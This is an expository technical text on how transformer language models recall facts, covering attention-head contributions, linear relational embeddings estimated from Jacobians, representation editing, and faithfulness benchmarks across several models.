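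Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. These figures exclude several components that mainly suppressed the score. The balance varied by relation; removing the relation heads' direct contribution increased the model's loss by about 710 per cent on prompts about the country a landmark is in, but by only 11 per cent on prompts about the main nutrient in a food. The categories are somewhat arbitrary, since a head counted as a subject or relation head only if one source outweighed the other by more than ten to one. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary with mixed heads is fuzzy.

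*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that such a division of labour can be enough in principle, by constructing a one-layer network without MLPs in which a relation head and a subject head together determine the attribute. Recall therefore doesn't require a head that selects the right attribute alone, though large trained models may not work in the same way.

The additive account is compatible with most of the evidence for extraction. Geva and colleagues measured the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and the answer can rank first in that sum without ranking first in any single head's output. Blocking the relation's positions would reduce extraction on either account, because it both changes the query and removes what relation heads write directly. Agarwal's patches are also compatible with either account. If heads always bring both "Paris" and "French"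 from "France", a state that already favours languages is enough to make the result "French".

The accounts differ on whether the relation changes how much each head attends to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads where it does, all of them for country attributes. One of these attends to the subject more when the prompt asks for a country or city. They considered the mechanism relatively unimportant.

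Newer evidence gives it a larger role. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies prompts that specify a time on which the correct object depends. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject's final token. To test whether this mattered, the study removed only what individual heads carried from that token to the prediction position, leaving the rest of each head's output in place. The relation-sensitive heads supported the prediction. In these prompts, the time makes the subject's state favour the object valid at that time, and the relation then affects how the model reads that state.

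Both mechanisms probably operate, and their relative importance may depend on the model and the kind of prompt. The relation clearly influences which attribute the model outputs, but it is less likely to do so mainly by making attention extract only that attribute.

### Reading the relation from the heads

If different relations produce different mixtures of head outputs, an observer should be able to identify the relation from the mixture. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested this with linear probes on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Their prompts gave a passage with the names blanked out and had the model fill them in. They probed the position just before the object, keeping each head's contribution separate:

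$$\Delta_h = W_{O,h} \sum_j \alpha_{h,j} V_h(j)$$

Here $V_h(j)$ is the value vector that head $h$ computes at position $j$. The probe learned from five examples of each of five relations and then classified new examples, so chance accuracy was 20 per cent. Its accuracy was about 90 to 91 per cent with separate head contributions and 75 to 87 per cent with the full attention state at the same position. Combining the heads therefore seems to obscure some information about the relation.

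This advantage depends on having enough examples. With one example per relation, the separate contributions gave 38 to 43 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 to 66 per cent for the full attention state. One likely reason is that the method uses the examples to choose a few thousand features from a much larger number, which is hard to do well with a single example.

When the probe used only what each head took from the subject's final token, its accuracy in the five-example test fell to about 65 per cent. Most of that accuracy need not come from the relation directing attention, because the subject alone can suggest the relation. A star suggests "constellation" and a singer suggests "voice type", so the probe may partly be recognising what kind of thing the subject is. The 65 per cent figure could also understate what heads read from the subject, because the dataset sometimes marks one name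 as the subject when the model relies on another name for the same thing.

A harder test with 16 relations is consistent with the first of these explanations. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 99 per cent for "constellation" but only 38 to 48 per cent for "mother", "child" and "spouse", all of which can have a person as the subject. Popovič and Färber found that precision was generally lower for relations whose subject and object were also linked in other ways. They suggest that several relations between the same pair may overlap in the model's state, although their evidence is correlational. This is especially relevant to "mother" and "child", which can link the same two people with the roles reversed.

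These probes show that the relation can be decoded from the heads' outputs, but not that the model uses the features the probes rely on. Popovič and Färber make the same distinction about their method for tracing a probe's decision back to individual heads and tokens.

### Two positions until the late layers

When a model processes a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", it holds the parts of the fact at different positions for much of the network's depth. In the middle layers, the state at "Davis" may already encode the trumpet, while the state at the prediction position encodes the relation but usually not yet the answer. Probing only the subject's final token could therefore show that the model associates Miles Davis with the trumpet, but not that it is about to name his instrument.

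The separation is not always complete. In Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the relation's tokens but still favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. Facts about the subject had evidently moved to the relation's tokens before the head read them. They saw much less of this in the relation heads of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and they expect larger models to use more sophisticated mechanisms.

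Word order also matters. In "the agent protects the user from the company", the verb comes before "user", so the state at "user" can combine the relation with one of its arguments before the model reaches the end of the sentence.

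## The affine map from subject to object: definition and estimation

A transformer runs many layers of attention and MLPs between the subject's middle-layer state and the prediction. Hernandez and colleagues propose approximating all of these layers with an affine map, which they call a linear relational embedding (LRE), after a much older method for representing relations in small datasets.

### Relations as matrices

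In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix should give a vector close to the object's. Their simplest example is arithmetic modulo 10, where 9 + 3 = 2. If the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, then "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees. It takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, the position of 7. The learning procedure found an equivalent layout from 70 of the 90 possible facts, and then completed all 90 correctly.

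The procedure could not simply minimise the distance between the product and the right object, because setting every vector to zero would do that perfectly. Instead, for a fact with subject $a$, relation matrix $R$ and a single correct object $b$, it maximised

$$\log \frac{e^{-\|Ra-b\|^2}}{\sum_{v} e^{-\|Ra-v\|^2}}$$

where $v$ runs over all the concept vectors. The product doesn't have to equal $b$, but it has to be closer to $b$ than to the alternatives.

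The method also worked on family trees. It completed all 112 facts even when 12 were withheld, including both facts naming Colin's aunts. On a real family of 49 people, most of its errors on withheld facts came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which wrongly counts a man as his own brother. Paccanaro and Hinton attributed these errors to the lack of an explicit mechanism for variable binding, a way to track which person fills which place in the relation.

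A simpler scheme would give each relation only a vector $b$ and compute the object as $s + b$. This translation fails for the digits. Adding 1 ten times should lead back to the starting digit, but ten translations lead to $s + 10b$, which equals $s$ only if $b$ is zero. A translation also preserves every difference between subjects. Miles Davis and another trumpeter differ in birthplace and much else, and their vectors would differ by just as much after the translation as before it. With an affine map, the difference becomes

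$$(Ws_1 + b) - (Ws_2 + b) = W(s_1 - s_2)$$

which can be close to zero if $W$ suppresses the directions in which the two trumpeters differ.

Hernandez and colleagues found that, in GPT-J, the affine map matched the model's answers more often than a translation did for every category of relation they tested. The contribution of $b$ varies with the type of relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested $Ws$ alone on the same model. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, $Ws$ matched the model's answers 90 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the affine map. For other relations, $Ws$ matched 40 per cent of the time and the affine map 61 per cent.

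### From a whole network to one matrix

Paccanaro and Hinton learned the vectors and matrices together, so the vectors could adapt to make the relations linear. A trained language model already has its own vectors, and Hernandez and colleagues ask whether the model behaves as if it applied an affine map to those vectors.

Let $s$ be the hidden state at the subject's final token after a chosen layer, $o$ the last-layer state at the prediction position, and $c$ the context, which names the relation. The function $F(s, c) = o$ represents all the model's computation from $s$ to $o$. For "Miles Davis plays the", $F$ includes the remaining layers at "Davis", the processing of "plays the", and the attention that connects these positions.

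The Jacobian $J$ of $F$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to $s$. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which coordinate $j$ of the output changes with coordinate $k$ of the subject's state. Near a subject $s_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$F(s,c) \approx F(s_0,c) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \big[F(s_0,c) - Js_0\big]$$

The term in square brackets doesn't depend on $s$, so the right-hand side is an affine map with $W = J$ and $b = F(s_0,c) - Js_0$.

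Any differentiable function has an approximation like this close to $s_0$, so the equation alone isn't specific to language models. The empirical claim is that a single $W$ and $b$ will also work for subjects further from $s_0$. For example, a map that works for Miles Davis should also produce "tuba" for Carol Jantsch.

To get one map per relation, Hernandez and colleagues average over eight subjects:

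$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i,c_i) - J_i s_i\big]$$

Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian at subject $s_i$. Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven facts as worked examples, which makes the model more likely to answer with the intended kind of object. Because these examples come before the subject, they could adapt its state to the relation. But the maps did about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, so this adaptation doesn't seem necessary.

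At most eight examples fitted on one graphics card, and for most relations the scores had begun to level off after five. The procedure can work with so few examples because each Jacobian supplies a value for every entry of the matrix. An ordinary linear regression has to estimate millions of entries from only eight pairs of states, and it was less accurate in the paper's comparison.

The map's accuracy also depends on the choice of layer. For the sport an athlete plays, the map works from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, then its accuracy drops sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that in later layers, the state at the subject's final token holds less information about the subject and more about the next word, such as "plays". To check this, they removed the relation's words from the prompts so that the sport came immediately after the name. Accuracy then kept improving in the later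 layers, consistent with their explanation.

### Why a deep network could behave this way

Part of the explanation is that, with its attention weight fixed, a head's read-out from the subject's final token is linear in $s$, a property that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) build on in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The total for all the heads in one layer is then

$$\sum_h \alpha_h W_O^h W_V^h s = \Big(\sum_h \alpha_h W_O^h W_V^h\Big)s$$

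where $\alpha_h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to that token. The sum in brackets is a single matrix. If the weights are similar for every musician, so is the matrix, and whatever the heads read from the relation's tokens can go into $b$. (If the relation has little effect on how much most heads attend to the subject, as Chughtai and colleagues found, this simple picture implies that different relations share much of the same matrix.)

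This picture leaves out several nonlinear steps. The attention weights depend on $s$ through the key vector, so they can differ between subjects. Normalization rescales each state by an amount that depends on that state. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLPs, but in a full transformer, later MLPs process the subject's state further and also act at the prediction position. The Jacobian captures how all these steps respond to very small changes in $s$, but an affine map can't reproduce their effect if they respond differently to the larger differences between subjects.

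*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how much of the non-linearity comes from these changing quantities. Golden made the whole model linear by holding the attention weights, the normalization and the gating part of the MLPs' activation functions at the values they took on one prompt. Multiplying the prompt's token vectors by the resulting matrices reproduced the output state with a relative error of about one in a million. The experiment covered several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

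However, the matrices reproduce the output only for that exact prompt. It is easy to find a matrix that works for one input, since $yx^T/(x^Tx)$ maps any non-zero input $x$ to any output $y$. Golden's result is therefore compatible with every subject requiring a different matrix. For a single LRE to work across subjects, the quantities that Golden froze must stay roughly the same from one subject to the next, or their changes must largely cancel. This is plausible when the prompts share their wording and the subjects are all of one kind, but it must be tested for each relation.

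### Why the map needs a scale factor

The averaged Jacobian gives too small a change in output from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues correct for this by multiplying it by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta Ws + b$$

A one-dimensional toy example, not from the paper, shows how the problem can arise. Take $F(s) = \tanh(2s)$, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and suppose the two known subjects are at $s = 1$ and $s = -1$. The slope at each point is about 0.14, but between them the function rises from −0.96 to 0.96, an average slope of 0.96. Averaging the two tangent lines gives $W = 0.14$ and $b = 0$, so the map outputs 0.14 at $s = 1$, where the true value is 0.96. Setting $\beta$ to about 6.8 corrects the output at both points.

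A language model could behave similarly if its answer is stable under small changes to a known subject's state but changes somewhere between two subjects. Hernandez and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the actual change in $F$ between pairs of subjects with the change that $W$ predicts. On average, the actual change was 2.5 times as large as the predicted change for an athlete's sport, 3.1 times for the category an object belongs to, 4.2 times for a country's capital and 4.3 times for the birthplace a name suggests. They also suggest normalization as a reason the map may get the direction of a change right but not its size.

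Hernandez and colleagues justify the mean Jacobian by assuming that deviations from a linear model have an average slope of zero. These ratios count against that assumption, because they should be close to 1 if it holds. The scale factor therefore compensates for a systematic error in the estimate.

Scaling affects which object comes out on top because it applies only to the part of the formula that contains $s$. Rohweder and colleagues make this clear by writing the map as

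$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(s_i) + \beta J_i(s - s_i)\big]$$

The average of the $F(s_i)$ is an anchor that is the same for every subject. Without scaling, it dominates, and the map gives much the same object for everyone. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to what distinguishes the new subject from the reference subjects. (This version also scales the Jacobian inside $b$, whereas Hernandez and colleagues leave $b$ alone. For $\beta$ other than 1, the two versions differ by a constant vector, so their scores are not exactly comparable.)

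When $\beta$ is 0, the map gives every subject of a relation the same object. In GPT-J, that object matched the model's answer 17 per cent of the time, averaged over relations. The average rose to 43 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 59 per cent at $\beta = 2.25$, the value that Hernandez and colleagues used for all relations. Nearby values did equally well. Xia and Kalita found that 7 worked best for their dataset, so the best value is not a fixed property of the model.

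### Faithfulness

Let $D(x)_t$ be the probability that the model assigns to token $t$ when its final state is $x$. For a subject that played no part in estimating the map, the map agrees with the model if

$$\arg\max_t D(\mathrm{LRE}(s))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s,c))_t$$

Faithfulness is the share of such subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own. A map can therefore count as faithful when it reproduces a model's mistake, but Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model completes correctly.

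The test also checks only the first token of the object. This is harmless for most relations, but the 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. A map that predicts "University" can therefore count as correct without identifying which university.

High faithfulness shows that the subject's state contains enough information to predict the model's answer, and that one affine map can extract it for new subjects. An ordinary probe supports a similar claim, but with more risk that the trained classifier has learned the task by itself, since the LRE comes from the model's own derivatives. The score still needs to be compared with chance. Rohweder and colleagues note that when a relation has very few possible objects, a map can be faithful by elimination without extracting much about the subject.

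As with a probe, a successful read-out doesn't show that the model uses the attribute. Hernandez and colleagues demonstrated this by prompting GPT-J to give false answers, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then starting the same sentence again. Across 11,891 such prompts, the true object was the model's top token 2 per cent of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the state at the last mention of the subject, the true object ranked first 54 per cent of the time. Both figures measure accuracy against the truth, not faithfulness.

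Low faithfulness is harder to interpret, because the attribute may be absent, the model may read it non-linearly, or the estimated map may be poor.

### Editing a subject by inverting the map

If later layers treat the subject's state roughly as the affine map does, inverting the map should show how to change the state to get a different object. Suppose that the model gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis, with states $s$ and $o$, and "guitar" for Cat Stevens, with states $s'$ and $o'$. If the map holds for both, then

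$$o = \beta Ws + b, \qquad o' = \beta Ws' + b$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $b$:

$$o' - o = \beta W(s' - s)$$

The required change to Miles Davis's state is therefore $\Delta s = \frac{1}{\beta}W^{-1}(o' - o)$. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits had to be larger than this to work well, so they multiplied by $\beta$ and used

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

If the affine map were exact, this edit would overshoot, producing $o + \beta(o' - o)$ instead of $o'$.

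A full inverse of $W$ works badly in practice. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^T$$

which means that an input along direction $v_k$ produces an output along direction $u_k$, multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_k$. The inverse has to divide by $\sigma_k$, so it greatly magnifies anything along directions where $\sigma_k$ is small.

With made-up numbers, suppose that $W$ has singular values of 10 and 0.01, and that $o' - o$ has a meaningful component of 5 along $u_1$ and a noisy component of 0.1 along $u_2$. The full inverse changes the state by 0.5 along $v_1$ and by 10 along $v_2$, so noise makes up nearly all of the edit. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the $\rho$ largest singular values:

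$$W^{\dagger} = \sum_{k=1}^{\rho} \frac{1}{\sigma_k} v_k u_k^T$$

In GPT-J, $\rho$, the number of directions kept, was chosen separately for each relation and ranged from 17 to 243. Setting it too low discards useful parts of the map, and setting it too high reintroduces the noise.

For the instrument relation, the edit is applied at layer 9, and $W^{\dagger}$ keeps 198 directions. Running the model on a prompt about Cat Stevens gives $o'$, from which the change $\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$ is computed without using the middle-layer state for Cat Stevens. This change is added to the state at "Davis", and the model then finishes processing the original prompt. GPT-J continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet in his band" before the edit and "guitar live with his band" after it.

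An edit succeeds if the new object's first token becomes the model's top prediction:

$$\arg\max_t D\big(F(s + \Delta s, c)\big)_t = \arg\max_t D(o')_t$$

Edit success is the share of attempts for which this holds. Hernandez and colleagues call it causality.

The edit closely matched the effect of replacing $s$ with the real $s'$, across layers and for several relations. If it worked simply by writing the answer at the subject's token for attention to copy, replacing the subject's state with $o'$ itself, or with the unembedding matrix's row for the new object, should have given similar results. Neither replacement gave the same pattern of results as the edit. This is good evidence that the inverted map finds a change that affects the model much as a change of subject does. In another example that supports this, GPT-J after an edit gives "walked" as the past tense of "close", which is still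 a past tense but of a different verb.

Edit success, unlike faithfulness alone, is evidence that the model uses the information at the subject's token. It is a weaker test of whether the affine map is accurate, because a large change to the subject's representation in roughly the right direction can make the new object the model's top prediction. Edit success in GPT-J averaged 81 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for faithfulness, but Hernandez and colleagues had chosen the layer and rank that made the edits work best.

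The two scores tend to be high for the same relations, with a correlation of 0.84. Hernandez and colleagues chose $\beta$ to make the scores agree as well as possible, which somewhat inflates the correlation. At $\beta = 1$, it was 0.58.

An edit can also fail for reasons unrelated to the map. Changing one state at layer 9 does not remove the information that earlier layers have already passed from "Davis" to later positions. At deeper layers, more of this information has been passed on, so even inserting the real $s'$ is less effective. A fair test therefore compares the edit with inserting the real $s'$ at the same layer.

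In both tests, the experimenter also decides that the state at "Davis" belongs to the subject and that the final state will supply the object, so neither score can show whether the model itself represents which entity fills which role.

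## Which relations are close to affine and which are not

Hernandez and colleagues estimated affine maps for 47 relations in GPT-J. Of these, 26 are factual (such as a country's capital), 8 are commonsense (the colour of a fruit), 6 are linguistic (the past tense of a verb) and 7 reflect biases (the gender the model associates with an occupation). Faithfulness exceeded 60 per cent for 48 per cent of the relations but was close to zero for others. The table gives some of the scores, each averaged over 24 random draws of the eight example facts.

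| Relation | Possible objects | Faithfulness (%) | Edit success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92 | 99 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76 | 94 |
| Person's native language | 30 | 65 | 87 |
| Person's university | 69 | 64 | 91 |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | 59 | 76 |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 49 | 66 |
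| City's country | 21 | 44 | 89 |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 41 | 27 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21 | 49 |
| Pokémon's evolution | 44 | 15 | 25 |
| Person's father | 968 | 7 | 28 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6 | 31 |

The 48 per cent figure depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent faithfulness, about two-thirds of the relations would pass, including the one that links Miles Davis to the trumpet.

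Scores also vary widely with the type of relation. The published scores average 83 per cent for biases, 78 for linguistic relations, 64 for common sense and 48 for facts. Only 7 of the 26 factual relations score above 60 per cent. The evidence for an affine read-out is therefore weakest for facts about named things, the subject of most research on recall.

Some of the scores rest on few examples. Estimating the map uses eight of the dataset's 24 countries, which leaves 16 for testing, so each one accounts for about 6 points of the score for capitals. Other relations have plenty of examples, but GPT-J gets most of them wrong. It gave the right occupation for only about 130 of 821 people, and the test excludes the rest. The people it got right are probably the better-known ones, so the scores may not carry over to obscure subjects.

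Hernandez and colleagues repeated the work on GPT-2 XL and on LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. The ranking of relations in GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with the ranking in GPT-2 XL and at 0.71 with the one in LLaMA-13B. The correlation between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B was lower, at 0.58. The spread is also wide in a more recent model, OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5 per cent for capitals and 7.5 per cent for fathers.

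### Could something simpler explain the high scores?

Hernandez and colleagues compared the affine map with four alternatives, and it was the most faithful in every group of relations.

The simplest alternative applies the unembedding matrix directly to the subject's state. It works less well, which suggests that the state is not already in the form of a prediction and that a relation's map is needed to transform it. Another alternative adds the same vector to every subject's state for a given relation. It also scores lower, which is evidence against the idea that a relation is just a fixed offset.

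A third applies the affine map to the subject's raw token vector, before any layer has run. This tests whether the name alone is enough, since "Germany" might suggest "Berlin" without any enrichment. The scores were much lower, which fits the evidence that early layers add the attributes. Familiar names may be exceptions that need little enrichment. When Hernandez and colleagues looked for the best layer for editing each relation, the raw token vectors worked best for the gender of a name and the year of a president's election, layer 1 for a country's language, and layer 3 for its capital.

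The fourth alternative, a linear regression fitted to the same eight facts, did worse than the Jacobian. A regression fitted to hundreds of facts might do much better, so this comparison doesn't show that the Jacobian gives the best possible linear map.

None of these comparisons tests whether the map mostly gives one common answer. The maps consistently beat the random-guess baseline that Hernandez and colleagues plot for each relation, but random guessing is easy to beat when one object is much more common than the others. A fairer baseline would always give the most common object.

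For the native-language relation, the affine map's faithfulness in GPT-J is 65 per cent, but this score is hard to interpret without a majority-answer baseline. Rohweder and colleagues used a subset of 100 people from the dataset, of whom 69 were French speakers, and OLMo-3-7B answered "French" for 65 of those 69. Always answering "French" would therefore match OLMo-3-7B at least 65 per cent of the time. The comparison with the GPT-J score isn't exact, because the subjects and the model differ.

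The same goes for universities, because the single token "University" can count as a match. OLMo-3-7B gave that token for 54 of 91 people, or 59 per cent, not far below the map's 64 per cent in GPT-J. All six bias relations with published scores have at most eight possible objects (four have only two), so that group's high average may overstate how much the maps extract.

Capitals are much better evidence. Each country has a different capital, so none of the 16 correct answers in a test appears among the eight examples used to estimate the map. Giving the same answer for every country would get at most one right, so a map that gets 88 per cent right must be using information specific to each country.

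### Chief executives and parents

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried could match its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. Changing the layer or the example facts made no difference. The researchers conclude that the model uses some more complicated, non-linear procedure for these facts.

Faithfulness for fathers is 7 per cent, even though the scoring is lenient. A map has to match only the first token of the model's answer, and the 968 fathers in the dataset have only 400 different first tokens, so it can match without identifying the right man.

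Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the lowest-scoring relations tend to have names of people or companies as objects. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode reliably in linear form at a single layer. But the number of objects can't be the whole explanation, because the past-tense relation has 76 possible objects and scores 95 per cent, while the Pokémon evolution relation has 44 and scores 15 per cent.

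There is also evidence that a transformer can encode a large set of objects linearly. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts in which each relation pairs 4,096 subjects one-to-one with 4,096 objects. When the vectors had enough dimensions, a linear map for each relation recovered nearly all the objects from the subjects' vectors, even for subjects not used to fit the map. These facts were as arbitrary as the names of chief executives. But the transformers had nothing else to learn, and training could arrange their vectors to suit the task.

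Ravfogel and colleagues fitted affine probes to many more than eight facts in five open pretrained models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the subjects and tested them on the rest. In three models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, they used an established set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. On this set, the probes ranked the first token of the true object highest for 53 to 55 per cent of subjects. Always giving the most common object would have scored 14 to 18 per cent.

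These figures measure accuracy against the truth, not faithfulness. The probes might also exploit associations that the model doesn't use, such as a link between a surname and a nationality. Still, the probe results make it less safe to infer that an attribute is absent or encoded non-linearly when a map built from eight examples fails. For chief executives in GPT-J, the evidence supports only the conclusion that averaging the model's own derivatives over eight companies doesn't give a map that works for other companies.

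### Why word forms do so well

Affine maps succeed most clearly on grammatical relations. Xia and Kalita tested word pairs from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each. In GPT-J, the matrix alone, without the added vector $b$ or the scale factor, reached 90 per cent faithfulness on word forms, nearly as much as the full affine map. The matrix alone did much worse on word meanings and general knowledge.

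One plausible reason is that forming a plural keeps most of the input word's meaning and changes one grammatical feature in the same way for every noun. A map estimated from eight examples can capture such a regular change. No similar regularity links companies to their chief executives. The matrix also produces "children" from "child" and "women" from "woman", so it does more than add an "s".

The first-token rule can make scores misleading here too. When Xia and Kalita inspected the matrix's top predictions for one layer, all 42 plurals were full, correct forms. For nouns ending in "-ness", 7 were full forms, 35 were only the stem and 6 were wrong. If the tokenizer splits "righteousness" into pieces, a map may be counted as correct for predicting only the first piece, which the adjective "righteous" might share. In the relation that adds "over-" to an adjective, the correct answers have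 only four different first tokens, so adding a fixed vector can supply most of the answer. Consistent with this, prefix relations were among the few word-form relations where the added vector made a large difference.

Xia and Kalita found a similar pattern in other languages. In Llama-7b, the matrix alone scored 56 per cent on plurals across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, against 68 per cent for the affine map. On the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19 per cent and the affine map 70 per cent, while adding a vector to the subject's state without a matrix scored 45 per cent. The matrix seems to account for most of the affine map's accuracy on word forms, while much of its accuracy on colours seems to come from a vector common to all subjects.

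*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* finds a similar division in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and in the language models RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Linear encodings were nearly perfect for word forms, but errors were substantially higher for word meanings and general knowledge, especially when a subject can have several objects. The same problem affects the affine maps for GPT-J, since a fruit can have several colours but a map gives only one top answer. Hernandez and colleagues avoid part of the problem by scoring the map against the object the model itself predicts.

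### How an edit can succeed when the map predicts poorly

In GPT-J, inverting the maps worked better than using them directly, with edit success averaging 81 per cent and faithfulness 59 per cent. The gap was much wider for the country that a city is in, with 89 per cent edit success and 44 per cent faithfulness.

This is partly because an edit starts with more information. To predict the country for Paris, the map must produce "France" from the hidden state at "Paris" alone. To edit another city so that the model places it in France, the experimenter first runs the whole model on a French city and takes its final state, which already favours "France". The map then only has to convert the difference between two known answers into a change at the edited city's token. The added vector $b$ cancels out, so errors in $b$ don't affect the edit.

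The rest of the network can also correct an inaccurate edit. The function $\tanh(2s)$, which illustrated the need for a scale factor, shows how. The estimated slope there was 0.14. Suppose that the aim is to move the output from −0.96 to 0.96, starting from $s = -1$. Inverting the map gives a change of

$$\Delta s = \frac{0.96 - (-0.96)}{0.14} \approx 13.7$$

The correct change is 2, so the edit overshoots badly and ends at $s \approx 12.7$. But the function is flat there, with a value of 1.00, so the output is still almost right. If a language model's answer is similarly stable once the state has moved far enough towards the new subject, an edit can succeed even though the map gives the wrong size for the change.

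Hernandez and colleagues chose the settings that made the edits work best, so the 59 per cent average for faithfulness is not the highest the method could reach. When they chose the settings for faithfulness instead, the correlation between the two scores fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

Constellations are a rare case where edits made with the map's inverse do worse than the map itself, with 27 per cent success against 41 per cent faithfulness, so a map can sometimes read an attribute that its inverse can't reliably change.

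### Late layers and subjects without a relation

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, editing worked best at layer 11 or earlier for all the relations. Faithfulness usually falls only at later layers, as it does for the relation between an athlete and their sport. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the fall to the model replacing the subject's attributes with information about the next word.

The fall could have a simpler cause. The Jacobian measures how much the final prediction changes when the subject's state changes. Once attention has carried the sport to the prediction position, later layers probably use little information from the subject's token. The Jacobian then shrinks, and the map gives nearly the same answer for every athlete, even if the subject's state still contains the sport. Agarwal's patching results fit this explanation, since swapping the subject's state in late layers rarely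 changed the answer.

The probes that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on Wikipedia facts don't depend on what later layers read. Their accuracy peaked about three-quarters of the way through the network and dipped only slightly at the final layer, so the attributes remain decodable into the late layers, at least in those newer models. The experiment in which Hernandez and colleagues removed the relation's words can't distinguish the two explanations. When "basketball" comes straight after "LeBron James", the model predicts the next word from the end of the name, so the state there keeps affecting the output and also has to represent the sport as the next word.

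The maps work on states from prompts that contain only a name, which supports the view that the model assembles a subject's attributes before it is asked anything, at least for subjects it recognises. But a name alone can be ambiguous. The prompt "rho01 Cnc is known for", which names a star, led OLMo-3-7B to associations with machining, because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

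### Reading an attribute that the model does not output

Because the maps work without the relation in the prompt, an observer can apply any relation's map to any hidden state. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. It applies the affine map to a hidden state $h$, followed by the unembedding matrix and softmax $D$:

$$D(\mathrm{LRE}(h))$$

The result is a probability for every vocabulary token, which the observer can display at each layer and position. Bill Bradley, a US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton. For the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", one lens decodes his sport and another decodes his university from the same hidden states.

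The main test used the prompts, described earlier, that bait GPT-J into repeating a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. It included only facts that the model completes correctly without the bait. The true object ranked first in 54 per cent of lens readings and 2 per cent of the model's own outputs. In another version, where the prompt stated the falsehood once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly, the figures were 63 per cent and 3 per cent.

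The contrast is smaller for the top three predictions than for the first alone. With repeated falsehoods, the true object was in the model's top three 41 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the lens, so the model's output also often contained some information about the true answer.

The 54 per cent is close to the maps' average faithfulness of 59 per cent on ordinary prompts, although one figure pools all the prompts and the other averages over relations. The bait may therefore barely change the attributes at the subject's token and mainly affect later computation, for instance by leading attention to copy "Oslo" from earlier in the prompt.

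The lens shows what the model associates with England. This is the same whether the model goes on to answer truthfully, repeat a falsehood or write about something else, so the lens is unsuitable as a lie detector. For relations with low faithfulness, its output will also differ from many correct answers, so a mismatch between the lens and the model's answer is informative only where the map is already reliable.

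### Does the wording of the relation matter?

If a map captures a relation, rewording the prompt should make little difference. Hernandez and colleagues tried four wordings for capitals, including "The capital of France is" and "What is the capital of France? It is the city of". Faithfulness stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. They tried three wordings each for an athlete's sport, where faithfulness ranged from 78 to 81 per cent, and for occupations, where it ranged from 41 to 46 per cent. Edit success varied by at most 3 points across wordings.

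Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, used a different method and found larger effects in some cases. Their subjects are whole sentences, and their relations are questions about those sentences, such as what language a sentence is in, what tense it has or whether it is true. They record the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers when asked the question, and train a linear probe to reproduce them from the model's state after reading the sentence alone. They train the probe on thousands of sentences by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the model's.

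In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe matched the model's top answers with F1 scores of 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense and 0.94 for truth. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the score for language was only 0.62.

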